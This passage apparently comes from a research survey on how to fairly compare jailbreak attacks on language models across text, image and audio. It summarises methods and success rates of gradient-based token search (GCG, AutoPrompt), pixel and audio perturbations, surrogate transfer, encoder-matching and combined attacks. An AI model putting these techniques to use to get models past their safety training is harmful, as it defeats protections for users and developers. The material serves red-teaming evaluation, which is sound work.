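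If a study's budget were computation, taking one response per version in every channel would therefore put audio at a disadvantage, even though it would seem fair. By Biroli's formula, when r is 4, an attacker who takes one response per version needs about 2.4 times as much computation as one who takes nine, for the same chance of breaking a typical request. When r is 0.4, the extra computation is only about 11%. If the budget were target calls, one response per version would be the best choice in every channel, because each call counts as one call however long the input is.

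The exact numbers are uncertain even for text. In a blind check of the responses that Biroli's main judge had flagged as harmful on this model, humans agreed on only 14%. The general form of the results held under a stricter judge, but the best split could differ. Biroli also tested only text models, mostly by adding noise to the vectors that represent the typed words. The chance of success might vary more or less among altered recordings or images, which would also change the best split.

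### Costs that no budget includes

None of these budgets includes the work of inventing an attack. Boreiko and colleagues point out that a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as zero FLOPs, and that some automated attacks start from prompts that people wrote in advance. In the main tests by He and colleagues, a set of eight templates called CodeAttack used no attacker calls and had an average success rate of 90.7%, second only to ReNeLLM. That count of zero leaves out the effort people had already put into writing and refining the templates.

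Boreiko et al. argue that ready-made templates have limited value because developers are likely to patch newer models against them. The CodeAttack results fit this view, since its eight templates succeeded on 97% of one list of requests with GPT-4o but 33% with GPT-5. He et al. used a different judge for GPT-5, but the same change of judge lowered the success rate on two other OpenAI models by only 3 and 6 points. An attacker who relies on templates must keep finding new ones, which takes human time that counts of calls and FLOPs leave out.

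*AudioJailbreak* describes changes to a recording that the attacker computes once and then applies to many requests. If the preparation takes F units of computation and each use takes v, the average over n requests is F/n + v per request. In a test with 200 requests, the preparation adds only F/200 to each, but an attacker with a single request would need all of F. A study that compares a reusable image or recording with a text attack that starts afresh for each request should therefore report F and v separately.

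Research effort is even harder to equalize. Chen and colleagues observed that text attacks have received far more of it, and *AudioJailbreak* lists only seven earlier attacks on audio. A study cannot correct for the difference by converting years of research into target calls.

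## Are images easier to attack, or is text harder to search?

The difference in research effort matters most for the oldest claim about weak channels, which is that images are easier to attack than text. The claim comes from white-box experiments in 2023, in which researchers used gradients to build attacks in both channels and the images worked far more often. Images may give an attacker more control over the model, or working texts may have existed that the search methods of the time failed to find. The models tested are long out of date, but the two explanations lead to different expectations for newer ones. If poor search caused the gap, it should shrink as text search improves.

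### Small steps and large jumps

In both channels, the attacker chooses a target text, such as the opening words of a compliant reply, and searches for an input that makes the model more likely to produce it. The attacker tracks progress with a number called the loss, which falls as the target becomes more probable.

A 224-by-224-pixel color image consists of 150,528 numbers, and a pixel attack can adjust all of them at every step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step is small, so the gradient usually predicts its effect well.

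Text can't be changed in small steps, because a program has to swap whole tokens and the new token's vector may be far from the old one. A gradient describes what happens close to the current vector, so it is much less accurate for a change that large.

GCG, the text search from the previous section, therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist single-token swaps. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each step has a million possible swaps. The original version tries 512 promising ones and keeps the best, so each step changes only one token.

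### One objective in two channels

Qi and colleagues compared image and text search on MiniGPT-4, an early open model that turns an image into 32 vectors and passes them to the language model Vicuna. They gave the text attack 32 tokens so both attacks filled the same number of positions. Both attacks had the same target, a set of 66 hateful sentences, and ran for 5,000 iterations. The text search took about 12 times as much computation and still ended with a higher loss.

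The researchers then put each finished attack before each of 40 harmful requests, collected ten responses per request and checked them by hand. The table shows the percentage of responses that were harmful. In the second row, no pixel value could change by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Input placed before the request | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
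|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless image | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Optimized image, small changes only | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Optimized image, no limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |
| Optimized text, no limit | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

The unlimited image beat the text in every category, but its lead was much larger for violence (60 points) than for identity attacks (20 points). For violence, the text attack did worse than no attack, where MiniGPT-4 saw a harmless image and complied half the time. The attack's odd words may have distracted the model from the request, which would lower the success rate without making the model safer.

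The percentages fit a list of 13, 9, 15 and 3 requests in the four categories. Weighted that way, the success rate is about 40% with the harmless image, 46% with the text and 82% with the unlimited image, so the text attack barely improved on the harmless image. It did better on 1,225 prompts designed to draw out toxic language, where 34.8% of responses were toxic with the harmless image, 54.8% with the text and 66.0% with the unlimited image. The image with small changes reached 53.6%, about the same as the text.

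Qi and colleagues used AutoPrompt, a 2020 method, for the text attack. They noted that no theory guarantees an advantage for images, and that better text search might narrow the gap between image and text attacks.

### Text attacks that missed known solutions

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* found an even larger gap with a simpler goal, making the model print a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens. Both text attacks could use up to 30 tokens. The better one, ARCA, succeeded in 84% of cases on GPT-2, an old model with no safety training, and in 61% on LLaMA. On Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained against toxic output, its success rate never exceeded 8%. The image attacks succeeded every time on all vision models tested, including two that use Vicuna as their language model.

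The paper's test cases, each with a solution already found by brute force, show why these figures don't prove that Vicuna resists text and not images. To build them, the researchers took short Wikipedia passages, tried up to a million token sequences in front of each, and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next. After "Barack", for instance, GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama", but an opening bracket earlier in the text can make it write a closing bracket instead. In each test, an attack had to choose tokens to put before a passage so that GPT-2 would write one of these rare continuations, about one in a million.

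When given ten times as many tokens, the ARCA attack solved 30.6% of the tests instead of 11.1%, and the GBDA attack solved 9.5% instead of 3.1%.

These failures don't measure GPT-2's resistance, since the model gives the desired output as soon as it receives the right input. They also suggest that ARCA's 8% success rate on Vicuna may understate how often a working text exists. If one existed for 72% of the toxic phrases and ARCA found it in 11.1% of those cases, ARCA would succeed on the observed 8%. The true share could be much lower or higher than 72%, because the brute-force search was computationally feasible only on GPT-2, and ARCA may miss more or fewer solutions on Vicuna.

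The paper conjectured that a better text search would succeed against models with safety training. Part of the argument was that image attacks had already found vectors that made the language model misbehave. This doesn't prove the conjecture, because an image encoder can produce vectors that match no token in the vocabulary, so a harmful set of vectors may have no equivalent in text.

### Better text search

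The conjecture gained support within weeks, when *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., July 2023) introduced the GCG attack. In one test, attacks had to make a model output exact harmful strings averaging 16 tokens. GCG succeeded for 88% of the strings on a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and 57% on Llama 2, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt and none for GBDA.

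GCG and AutoPrompt both had 20 tokens, 500 steps and 512 trials per step. They differ in one detail. AutoPrompt picks a position in advance and looks for the best replacement there, whereas GCG considers replacements at every position. That small change more than tripled the success rate on Vicuna, with no change to the model. (The result isn't directly comparable with the earlier 8%, because GCG had the whole user message to itself and the earlier attacks had to work within a longer conversation.)

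Search was only part of the problem with the earlier text attacks. Zou and colleagues also tested GCG and AutoPrompt with the objective of making the model open its reply by agreeing to a harmful request. Any real attempt to carry out the request counted as a success. AutoPrompt, which had done so badly for Qi and colleagues, succeeded on 95% of requests on Vicuna, against 99% for GCG. A single AutoPrompt string that worked across many requests succeeded on 98% of new ones. Qi and colleagues had tested a larger Vicuna with an image encoder attached and judged responses differently, but the contrast suggests that their objective, a set of hateful sentences, was a poor one for text attacks, although it worked well for images. A comparison can therefore be unfair even when both channels have the same objective, since it may suit one of them better. The search method still mattered on Llama 2,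 which had stronger safety training. A single string succeeded on 84% of new requests with GCG and 35% with AutoPrompt.

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) attacked text models without a discrete token search. They directly changed the vectors at a few text positions, without requiring them to match any token. This makes the search as smooth as it is for pixels, without using an image or encoder. The attack needed nine iterations on average to get an affirmative reply. Schwinn and colleagues put it at four orders of magnitude faster than comparable token searches. With a separate attack for each request, it eventually succeeded on every request on every model in nearly all settings, and the lowest success rate was 99.4%.

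Those rates are generous because a request counted as broken if any step of the search produced a success, and the check mainly looked for refusal phrases. On Llama 2, counting only the first affirmative reply gave a rate as low as 68.5%. Even so, the experiment separates the effect of smoothly adjustable inputs from the effect of images, which the image studies had combined. The speed came from being able to adjust the vectors smoothly and did not depend on images.

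However, an attacker can't type these vectors into a chatbot. They have to run the model themselves to insert them, so the result doesn't make typed text a weaker channel. With images, an attacker can use the ordinary interface to give the model vectors that match no token.

Token search has remained difficult. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) called gradient-based text attacks "still unreliable" and noted that GCG makes 256,000 trials to write 20 tokens. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (May 2026) still named the discreteness of tokens as the main obstacle to this kind of search. Nasr and colleagues generally recommend attacks in ordinary wording, found by reinforcement learning, guided search or people. Their guided search succeeded more than 95% of the time against two defenses that had limited a fixed set of known attacks to success rates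 as low as 1%. A study that uses GCG as its only text attack may therefore leave out the strongest ones.

Searching for text attacks has become easier, though. *Claudini* (2026) describes how AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 4.6, studied 33 existing search algorithms for text attacks and wrote new ones. Old and new algorithms then ran with equal computation. On GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, the best existing algorithm got 19 of 40 harmful messages (48%) past the filter, and the best new one got 32 (80%). On Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents, the success rate rose from 82% to 100%. Neither task is a jailbreak of a chat model, but both results show how much a success rate can depend on the search algorithm.

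Some of the best new algorithms borrow from continuous search. They start with a blend of many tokens at each position, which gradients can adjust smoothly, and gradually narrow each blend to a single token. Most of the progress came from combining and tuning known methods. Tuning alone cut the loss of one leading algorithm by more than half on the targets used for the tuning. A study that runs its text attack with default settings can therefore make text look harder to attack than it is. *Claudini* covers only text, so it doesn't show how much pixel attacks would gain from the same effort.

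### Pixels and tokens on the same model

*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a fair test of pixel search against GCG. Both attacks were run on Meta's Chameleon-7B with the same objective, an affirmative reply to each of 80 harmful requests. There was no limit on how strange the image could look. Without an attack, 2.5% of the requests worked. The image attack worked on 71.3% and GCG on 63.8%, a difference of six requests.

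The image attack also took less computation. A successful attack in either channel needed about 100 steps. Each image step ran one forward and one backward pass over 1,024 image tokens. If a backward pass takes as much computation as three forward passes, the image attack used about 400,000 token operations in total. GCG, the text attack, ran 512 forward passes per step over its 20 added tokens, for a total of just over a million token operations. That is about two and a half times as many, which Rando and colleagues round to three.

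That count leaves out the request and the target reply, which the model also processes in every pass. If they totalled 50 tokens, one GCG step would take about 36,000 token operations and one image step about 4,300, so the GCG step would take more than eight times as many. The image attack's advantage in computation is therefore probably larger than the paper suggests, though still smaller than the 12 times that Qi and colleagues reported.

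The advantage in success rate is less certain, because it depends on a change to the model. Chameleon rounds its image encoder's vectors to tokens from a fixed set before passing them to the language model, and this rounding blocks the gradient. Rando and colleagues trained a small network to stand in for the rounding step so that they could compute gradients back to the pixels. The 71.3% success rate was measured with the stand-in in place. When they sent the same images through Chameleon's own tokenizer, the rate dropped to 47.5%. For images made with another version of the stand-in, it dropped from 70.0% to zero.

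GCG needs no stand-in, because typed text skips the image tokenizer. On the unmodified model, text attacks succeeded on 51 of the 80 requests and image attacks on 38. Someone running their own copy of Chameleon could leave the stand-in in place and keep the higher success rate for images, but a person who can alter the model has better options than either attack. Rando and colleagues succeeded on 81.3% of requests by suppressing a pattern in the model's internal computations that is linked to refusal.

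*FORCE* (2025) compares optimized images with GCG text on five vision models, and neither does better on all five. Its image attack did better on InstructBLIP (92% against 53%), Idefics3 (64% against 34%) and Qwen2.5-VL (11% against 5%). GCG did better on a version of LLaVA (74% against 69%) and on Llama 3.2 Vision (13% against 2%). But the GCG strings came from a search on a separate model, Mistral-7B. The low GCG rates may be due to those strings transferring poorly, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a text search on each model would have done.

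### Counting the attacker's bits

Search aside, an image might still give an attacker more control than a short text. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, proposed a way to measure control by counting bits. Fort's attacks changed the vectors at the first few positions of the input and tried to make the model continue with a random string of tokens. The longest string that an attack could force at least half the time grew in proportion to the number of positions:

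t_max = κa

Here, a is the number of positions whose vectors the attacker controls, t_max is the length of the forced string in tokens, and κ is the number of output tokens that each controlled vector can determine.

To predict κ, Fort compared the bits going in with the bits coming out. A vector of d numbers, each stored with p bits, holds dp bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of size V takes log₂ V bits. If the attacker has to control χ bits of input to fix one bit of output, then

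κ = dp / (χ log₂ V).

With d = 512 dimensions, p = 16 bits per dimension and a vocabulary of V = 50,000 tokens, one vector holds 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits, and specifying one output token takes about 15.6 bits. If every input bit fixed one output bit, a single vector would determine about 525 tokens. Fort measured 24.2 tokens on Pythia-70m, a small research model of this size. That makes χ about 21.7, so the attacker has to control nearly 22 input bits to fix one output bit.

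The formula will always fit a single model, because Fort calculates χ from the measured κ. The test is whether χ stays the same across models. It ranged from 15 to 25 across five Pythia models, the largest with 40 times as many parameters as the smallest, and was 49 for Phi-1, a Microsoft model. The account therefore gives only a rough estimate of an attacker's control.

The paper also miscounts the possible values of a 512-number vector. It gives 2^2048, but the vector has 8,192 bits, so the correct count is 2^8192. The later calculations use the correct number of bits, so the error doesn't affect the results.

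Fort then attacked Pythia-70m by replacing tokens. It took about eight replaced tokens to force one output token, whereas an attack that changed vectors directly could force 24 output tokens per position. Controlling the vectors was therefore about 200 times as powerful per position. But a vector holds 525 times as many bits as a token, so tokens were more efficient per bit. The attacker needed 8.3 bits of token choice to fix one output bit, compared with 21.7 bits of vector. That is a ratio of 2.6, although the paper's introduction says the two are within a factor of 2.

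Fort suggests that tokens do better because the model was trained on them, and that the model may not use all 16 bits of each number. If only about six of those bits had any effect, the two methods would be equally strong per bit.

The figure of eight tokens also depends on the search, which went through the positions once and kept the best token at each. *Claudini* includes a similar task with 15 input tokens and ten random output tokens, or 1.5 input tokens for each output token. A solution should exist, because 15 tokens have room for the target and an instruction to repeat it. On new targets for Qwen2.5-7B, the best existing algorithm had an average loss of 2.45 even after tuning, while Claude's best algorithm reached 0.26. Better search may not explain the whole improvement over the eight-token figure, because Qwen2.5-7B is about 100 times the size of Pythia-70m and larger models may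 be easier to steer.

A jailbreak is also easier than forcing the model to output random tokens, because the attacker needs the model to start complying, and many different openings will work. GCG could often force a 16-token harmful sentence with 20 attack tokens. A short text evidently has enough capacity for that, although an image has far more.

### What the encoder does to the count

Fort treats models that accept images as a case where the attacker can change the vectors directly. But the attacker controls only the pixels, and the encoder computes the vectors from them. The number of bits in the vectors is therefore an upper limit on the attacker's control, and the actual control may be much lower.

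Suppose an encoder fed 32 vectors to a model the size of Pythia-70m. The vectors could hold 32 × 8,192 = 262,144 bits, compared with about 500 bits for 32 typed tokens. A 224-by-224 color image with eight bits per value contains about 1.2 million bits, more than the vectors can hold. But because an encoder is trained to describe pictures, it may give nearly the same vectors for many different images, and there may be useful vectors that no image produces.

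Counting possible inputs exaggerates the advantage of images. Qi and colleagues calculated that MiniGPT-4 can receive about 10^362,507 different images, while 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form only 10^128 texts. But most of those images are noise, and many differ by amounts that the encoder may ignore. A text attacker can also write more than 32 words. Fort's measurements imply that full control of 32 vectors gives an attacker about as much control as typing 6,400 tokens, a length that many current models accept. Searching over a text that long would be slow, because the model has to process all of it for every trial.

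Attacks on Chameleon show that extra capacity doesn't help an attacker who cannot search it well. Each of the model's 1,024 image tokens comes from a set of at most 16,384, so an image can hold up to 14 bits per token, or 14,336 bits in total. GCG's 20 text tokens hold roughly 312 bits. The image attack had up to about 46 times the capacity of the text attack, but it succeeded on fewer requests once the real tokenizer was back in place. In audio models that use discrete tokens, tokenization similarly breaks the path from the attacker's gradient to the recording.

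## How does the attacker's access change the ranking?

The comparisons between images and text in the previous section mostly assumed white-box access, which a customer of ChatGPT or Claude does not have. Losing it weakens some attacks more than others. A pixel attack needs gradients from some model, whereas a person can write a persuasive prompt without any. The ranking of channels can therefore change with the attacker's access.

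### Full weights

Access to a model's full weights helps attackers most with inputs that gradients can adjust smoothly, such as images. This gave image attacks an advantage on several models, although on Chameleon they led only when the model was altered.

*On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models* (Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow, 2026) compared two single-channel attacks on four open speech models and found that optimized audio was consistently weaker than optimized text, although sound is as adjustable as pixels. In both attacks, the harmful request was typed text. The text attack added a GCG string to the request, and the audio attack added a recording with optimized noise. With 16 added tokens, the text attack succeeded on 90.9% of requests on Qwen2-Audio and 59% on Qwen2.5-Omni. On Gemma 3n, a small Google model, it succeeded on only 3.0% with 64 tokens.

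Krishnan and colleagues suspect that the speech encoder dampens the noise. They also capped the change to each sound sample at 0.001, a tiny amount on the usual scale from −1 to 1, but let the text string contain almost any tokens. Their result therefore shows that text attacks beat very quiet noise, which is narrower than showing that they beat audio attacks in general.

### The encoder alone

Developers often build a vision model around an image encoder that someone else has published, so an attacker may have the encoder's weights but not the language model's. Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in pieces*, exploited this with CLIP, a widely used encoder from OpenAI. They chose a harmful picture and adjusted the pixels of a harmless-looking one until CLIP produced nearly the same vectors for both. This took 10 to 15 minutes on a single graphics card. They then sent the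 adjusted picture with a vague typed instruction, so the model had to take the harmful subject from the picture.

The best version of the attack, which used a picture as its target, succeeded in 87% of attempts on LLaVA and 63% on LLaMA-Adapter V2, both early open models now long outdated. When Shayegani and colleagues instead aimed for the vectors that CLIP gives to harmful text, success fell below 1%, probably because CLIP places the vectors for pictures and text in separate regions.

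Encoder access doesn't help with typed text, which passes through a lookup table instead of an encoder. A published audio encoder might be exploitable in the same way as CLIP, but this experiment covered only images. Even for images, encoder access mainly helps the attacker disguise the harmful picture. The language model receives nearly the same vectors from the adjusted picture as from the harmful one, so sending the harmful picture openly should work about as well, unless a person or a filter inspects it first.

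### A surrogate model

An attacker with no access to any part of the target model has to rely on transfer from a surrogate. Early image jailbreaks transferred poorly. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues attacked more than 40 open vision-language models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024). They optimized each image against either one model or eight at once, so that it would work with many different requests. The images always jailbroke the models used to make them but had almost no effect on any others, even those with the same encoder or the same language model.

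Jailbreak images transferred only between near-copies of a model. One image raised the harmfulness score of the model it was made on to about 87.5%. On three models that had started from identical weights but were trained on extra data, it raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Images made on eight near-copies of a target worked almost as well as images made on the target itself, with one exception. Few attackers have eight near-copies of a commercial model, but if a company lightly retrains a published model, they can use the published version as one close match.

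These findings contradicted an earlier paper by Niu and colleagues, which reported successful transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues object that Niu's team counted any response without a refusal phrase, even nonsense, as a success and did not report how often the models complied without the image. When Schaeffer's team sent one of that paper's example requests to LLaVA without an image, they got nearly the same harmful response. They also cite *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, a 2024 study of GPT-4V and five open models, which confirmed that image attacks such as that of Qi and colleagues transferred poorly.

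Optimized text transferred better between models, though not reliably. Zou and colleagues had optimized GCG strings on open models, and the strings also jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, which are all now obsolete. But *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024) reported that such strings did not transfer consistently, and in the later *FORCE* tests, transferred GCG strings worked far better on some models than on others.

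Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that image attacks may transfer badly because images give the attacker too much freedom. There are so many more possible images than GCG strings that a search over pixels can easily settle on a pattern that exploits the quirks of one model. This freedom would then make image attacks less effective on an unknown model, even though it helps them on a known one.

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) found support for this explanation in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. Their search restricted the image by rotating, resizing and moving it at random and by penalizing abrupt changes between neighboring pixels. It also rewarded responses with roughly the right meaning instead of exact words. When they removed the restrictions on the image, success on one list of requests rose from 82% to 90% on the surrogate but fell from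 72% to 52% on four other models.

The attack combined specially worded text with a single image, made on Qwen2-VL-7B and used for all requests. The table, which uses a different list of requests, shows the percentage on which each version succeeded.

| Target | No attack | Special wording only | Special wording and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9 | 10.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 35.8 |
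| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1 | 2.1 | 30.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4 | 91.2 | 92.9 |

The image added between 28 and 62 points on the first three models but less than two points on LLaVA, where the wording accounted for almost all of the 72-point gain. Without the middle column, that whole gain would appear to come from the image.

Three closed models were harder to break. The attack raised the average success rate on GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku from 20% to 32%. The percentages fit a list of about 50 requests, so the gain was only five to seven requests per model. Cui and colleagues also left out the most harmful requests. The closed-model results don't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the image.

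Attack images have since transferred to newer models. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that images made on Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded on 41.9% of requests on GPT-5.6 and 47.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those averages cover topics of very different seriousness. On GPT-5.6, the attack succeeded on 60% of requests for financial advice and 21% of requests about illegal activity. *Defense-to-Attack* (2025) reports success rates of 38% to 53% on an earlier Gemini model, depending on the list of requests, compared with less than 5% for the plain attack.

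The attack by Zhang and colleagues guided its search with two small classifiers trained on the target's responses to earlier attack images. Collecting those responses requires calls to the target that the success rate does not reflect. In tests on two open targets, removing either classifier lowered the success rate by 15 to 31 points.

But classifiers aren't essential for transfer. The image attack from *FORCE*, which uses none, reached 66% on InternVL3.5 and 75% on Gemma 3 in the same tests, about four points below the attack that uses them. Plain text succeeded on about 5% of requests on both models. The 2024 finding that optimized images rarely transfer therefore no longer holds. It is still unclear whether they transfer better than optimized text, because neither Zhang's team nor Cui's tested a GCG string made on the same surrogate against the same targets.

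### Commercial APIs and voice products

A customer who can send text and images through an API can use attacks that need no surrogate. The simplest image attack is to write the request inside a picture, as FigStep does. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, FigStep succeeded on 17.3% of requests to GPT-5.6 and 19.7% of requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Text attacks benefit most from this kind of access, because an attacker can reword a prompt after each refusal. TAP automates the rewording, and its success rate averaged 35.0% across three recent commercial models. That average and FigStep's rates can't be used to rank the channels, because they come from different requests, judges and call budgets. A customer can also try each channel in turn, and with enough calls will succeed at least as often as through the least protected channel alone.

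If a voice product accepts only speech, an attacker can't use typed text, images, or the noise attack of Krishnan and colleagues, which needs a typed request alongside the recording. The attacker can still choose what to say. *Divide and Conquer* (2024) describes VoiceJailbreak, an early attack on speech input that uses a fictional story to jailbreak the model and depends more on wording than on sound. Chen and colleagues found that text jailbreaks read aloud remain effective when audio is the only input.

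### Two channels at once

An attacker who can send text and audio in the same message has more access than one who must pick one. Krishnan and colleagues tested this with a joint attack called JAMA. At each step, JAMA uses a gradient to adjust the noise in the recording, then tries new text tokens alongside the altered recording. They report success rates 1.5 to 20 times those of single-channel attacks on the four models they tested: Audio Flamingo 3, Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma 3n.

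Ratios like these depend heavily on the single-channel success rate. A 20-fold gain is possible only if that rate is 5% or less. On Qwen2-Audio, where 16 text tokens already reached 90.9%, no attack could improve the rate by more than a tenth. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the best joint setting reached 79%, compared with 59% for 16 tokens of text alone. The joint attack had its clearest effect on Gemma 3n, which resisted both single-channel attacks, but even there it achieved high success rates only when the recording was music.

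The single-channel attacks used less total computation than the joint attack. Every attack ran for 1,000 steps, but each joint step updates both channels and processes the recording again with every candidate string. Krishnan and colleagues also built a sequential version that runs 1,000 text steps without audio and then 1,000 noise steps. In their timing test, it took between a quarter and a sixth of the joint attack's time. Since the text attack is the first half of the sequential version, the joint attack must have taken more than four times as long as text alone.

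The text attack was also weaker than it could have been. It tried 32 candidate strings per step, compared with 512 in the original GCG. In an appendix on their failed experiments, Krishnan and colleagues report that the joint attack added little at first, and that gains on Qwen2-Audio appeared when they shortened the text string. With a longer string, adding audio might have helped little on that model.

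*Mosaic* (Lan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) attacks closed models by shuffling the words of a request and optimizing the accompanying picture on three old open models. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the attack succeeded on 67.0% of requests, compared with 40.4% without the optimized picture and 51.9% without the shuffling. The pattern was similar on GPT-4o and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. The full attack can run for up to ten rounds and keeps the response that the judge rates most harmful. Lan and colleagues compare the versions' results, but not how many times each version called the target model.

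### A fair test for combined attacks

A combined attack should be compared with two alternatives, each given the same total budget. One is the best single-channel attack. The other splits the calls between separate attacks on each channel and counts a request as broken if either attack works. This second comparison tests whether combining the channels does more than trying each separately. Two channels may break different requests, in which case trying both raises the success rate even if neither channel makes the other more effective.

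Suppose a study has 100 requests and allows 40 calls to the target model for each. A text attack has a 5% chance per call on 40 of the requests and never works on the others. An image attack has the same chance on a different 30, and the remaining 30 resist both. If calls are independent, 20 calls break a vulnerable request with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, and 40 calls break it with probability 87%. Suppose also that a combined attack with 40 calls per request breaks 42 requests.

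| Attack | Calls per request | Requests broken |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 20 | 26 |
| Image only | 20 | 19 |
| Text only | 40 | 35 |
| Image only | 40 | 26 |
| Text and image separately | 20 each | 45 |
| Combined | 40 | 42 |

The combined attack breaks 42 requests and appears to be 1.6 times as strong as text if the single-channel attacks get only 20 calls. If text gets the full 40 calls, the advantage shrinks to 1.2 times. Splitting the 40 calls between the channels and trying them separately breaks 45 requests, slightly more than combining them. If both channels worked on the same 40 requests, splitting the calls would break only 35, and the combined attack's 42 would be a real gain.

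Published single-channel rates are sometimes enough to show that an attfack gains from combining text and images, without a new experiment. Let a and b be the success rates of the text and image attacks when each has the whole budget. Splitting the budget between the two attacks cannot break more than a + b of the requests, which is at most twice the larger rate. A combined attack that more than doubles the larger rate must therefore benefit from the combination itself.

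The larger gains that Krishnan and colleagues report are well above this threshold, while the 1.5-fold gains are below it. The single-channel attacks had less than the full computation budget, but that probably doesn't explain the largest gains. The sequential version used about as much computation as running each single-channel attack once, and its success rate was only about 10% below the joint attack's on average. Testing text and audio separately on Gemma 3n would therefore have missed most of the danger.

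The results of Lan and colleagues don't pass the test, because the success rates of their two reduced attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 add up to 92%, well above the full attack's 67%. If the two succeeded independently of each other, trying both would work on 1 − (0.596 × 0.481), or 71%, of requests. The real figure would probably be lower, since a request that resists one attack is likely to resist the other, and running both in full could take twice as many calls. A split-budget test could show whether the shuffled text and the optimized picture strengthen each other or succeed on different requests.

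## Can limits on what people notice be made equivalent?

Limits on how noticeable an attack may be are harder to equalize than limits on calls or computation, because people perceive text, images and audio differently. Researchers can count calls and computation in every channel, even if they disagree about which matters more. Some comparisons don't need a limit on noticeability.

### When the attacker has someone to hide from

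People who jailbreak their own chatbot don't need to hide the attack from anyone. But *AudioJailbreak* also considers an attacker who plays a sound just after somebody else has spoken to a voice assistant. The victim is in the room, so the sound must not arouse suspicion.

Some researchers nevertheless build a limit into the definition of a jailbreak. Wen and colleagues require the altered recording x* to stay within a distance ε of the original x:

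‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

Taken literally, a limit on what people notice rules out most spoken text attacks, because a recording of a reworded request is very different from a recording of the plain one. Yet any voice assistant user can try such an attack.

The limit set on one channel can decide which channel ranks higher. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested small pixel changes that make a model describe a different picture. This is not a jailbreak, but it relies on similar changes. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, the paper's new attack succeeded 20% of the time when each pixel value could change by at most 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, 69% at 8 and 94% at 16. If an image jailbreak behaved the same way, an unlimited text attack with a 50% success rate would beat it at a limit of 4 but lose at 8 and 16. In the toxic-language test by Qi and colleagues, the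 image attack beat the text attack when pixel changes were unlimited, but no longer did at a limit of 16.

If an attacker has to deceive a victim, a fair comparison limits how noticeable the attack can be in text as well as in images and audio. None of the three needs a limit when people are attacking their own chatbot.

### Pixels, decibels and words

A pixel limit is usually a maximum change, such as 16/255. Each pixel in a color image has three values between 0 and 255, so under this limit a value of 120 can become anything from 104 to 136. Every value in the image can change by that much at once.

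For sound, an amplitude cap works the same way. Samples run from −1 to 1, and under a cap of 0.02 a sample of 0.30 can move between 0.28 and 0.32. Other studies report a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the power of the recording with the power of the attacker's change:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(recording power / noise power)

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is in decibels (dB). A recording with 100 times the power of the noise has an SNR of 20 dB, and one with 1,000 times the power has 30 dB, so a higher SNR means the noise is quieter relative to the recording. The same noise can have very different SNRs depending on how loud the speech is. Power grows with the square of amplitude, so noise with an average amplitude of 0.01 gives an SNR of 20 dB under speech with an average amplitude of 0.1, but only 6 dB under speech at 0.02.

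An edit limit on text caps how many characters or words the attacker may change. Replacing two words in a ten-word sentence counts as a 20% change, whether the new words are synonyms or reverse the meaning. A perplexity threshold instead caps how unusual the wording is.

No formula converts 16 pixel levels into decibels or words, and borrowing a unit from another channel doesn't help. *SPIRIT* (2025) describes random noise in speech as 25/255, which is image notation for an amplitude of about 0.098. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021), noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gave most recordings an SNR of 10 to 14 dB. Uniformly distributed noise capped at 0.098 is about 5 dB quieter, so with equally loud speech the SNR would be roughly 15 to 19 dB. That is below the 20 to 25 dB that the 2021 paper gives as a rule of thumb for noise to be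 hard to hear.

Even an SNR depends on what counts as the original. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an attack on voice assistants that disguises its changes as room echo. For speech, the paper reports an SNR of 29 dB, compared with 10 dB for an attack with an amplitude cap. But it calculates the 29 dB against a recording that already has echo added, so the figure excludes the echo itself, which a listener might notice.

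### One limit for all text attacks

Boreiko and colleagues tried to put very different text attacks under a single limit. They counted how often each token follows each other token in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. The probability p of a pair is the number of times the pair occurs divided by the number of times its first token occurs, with a small correction for pairs that never occur. Eight tokens in a row form seven pairs, and their perplexity is

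(1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p₇)^(1/7)

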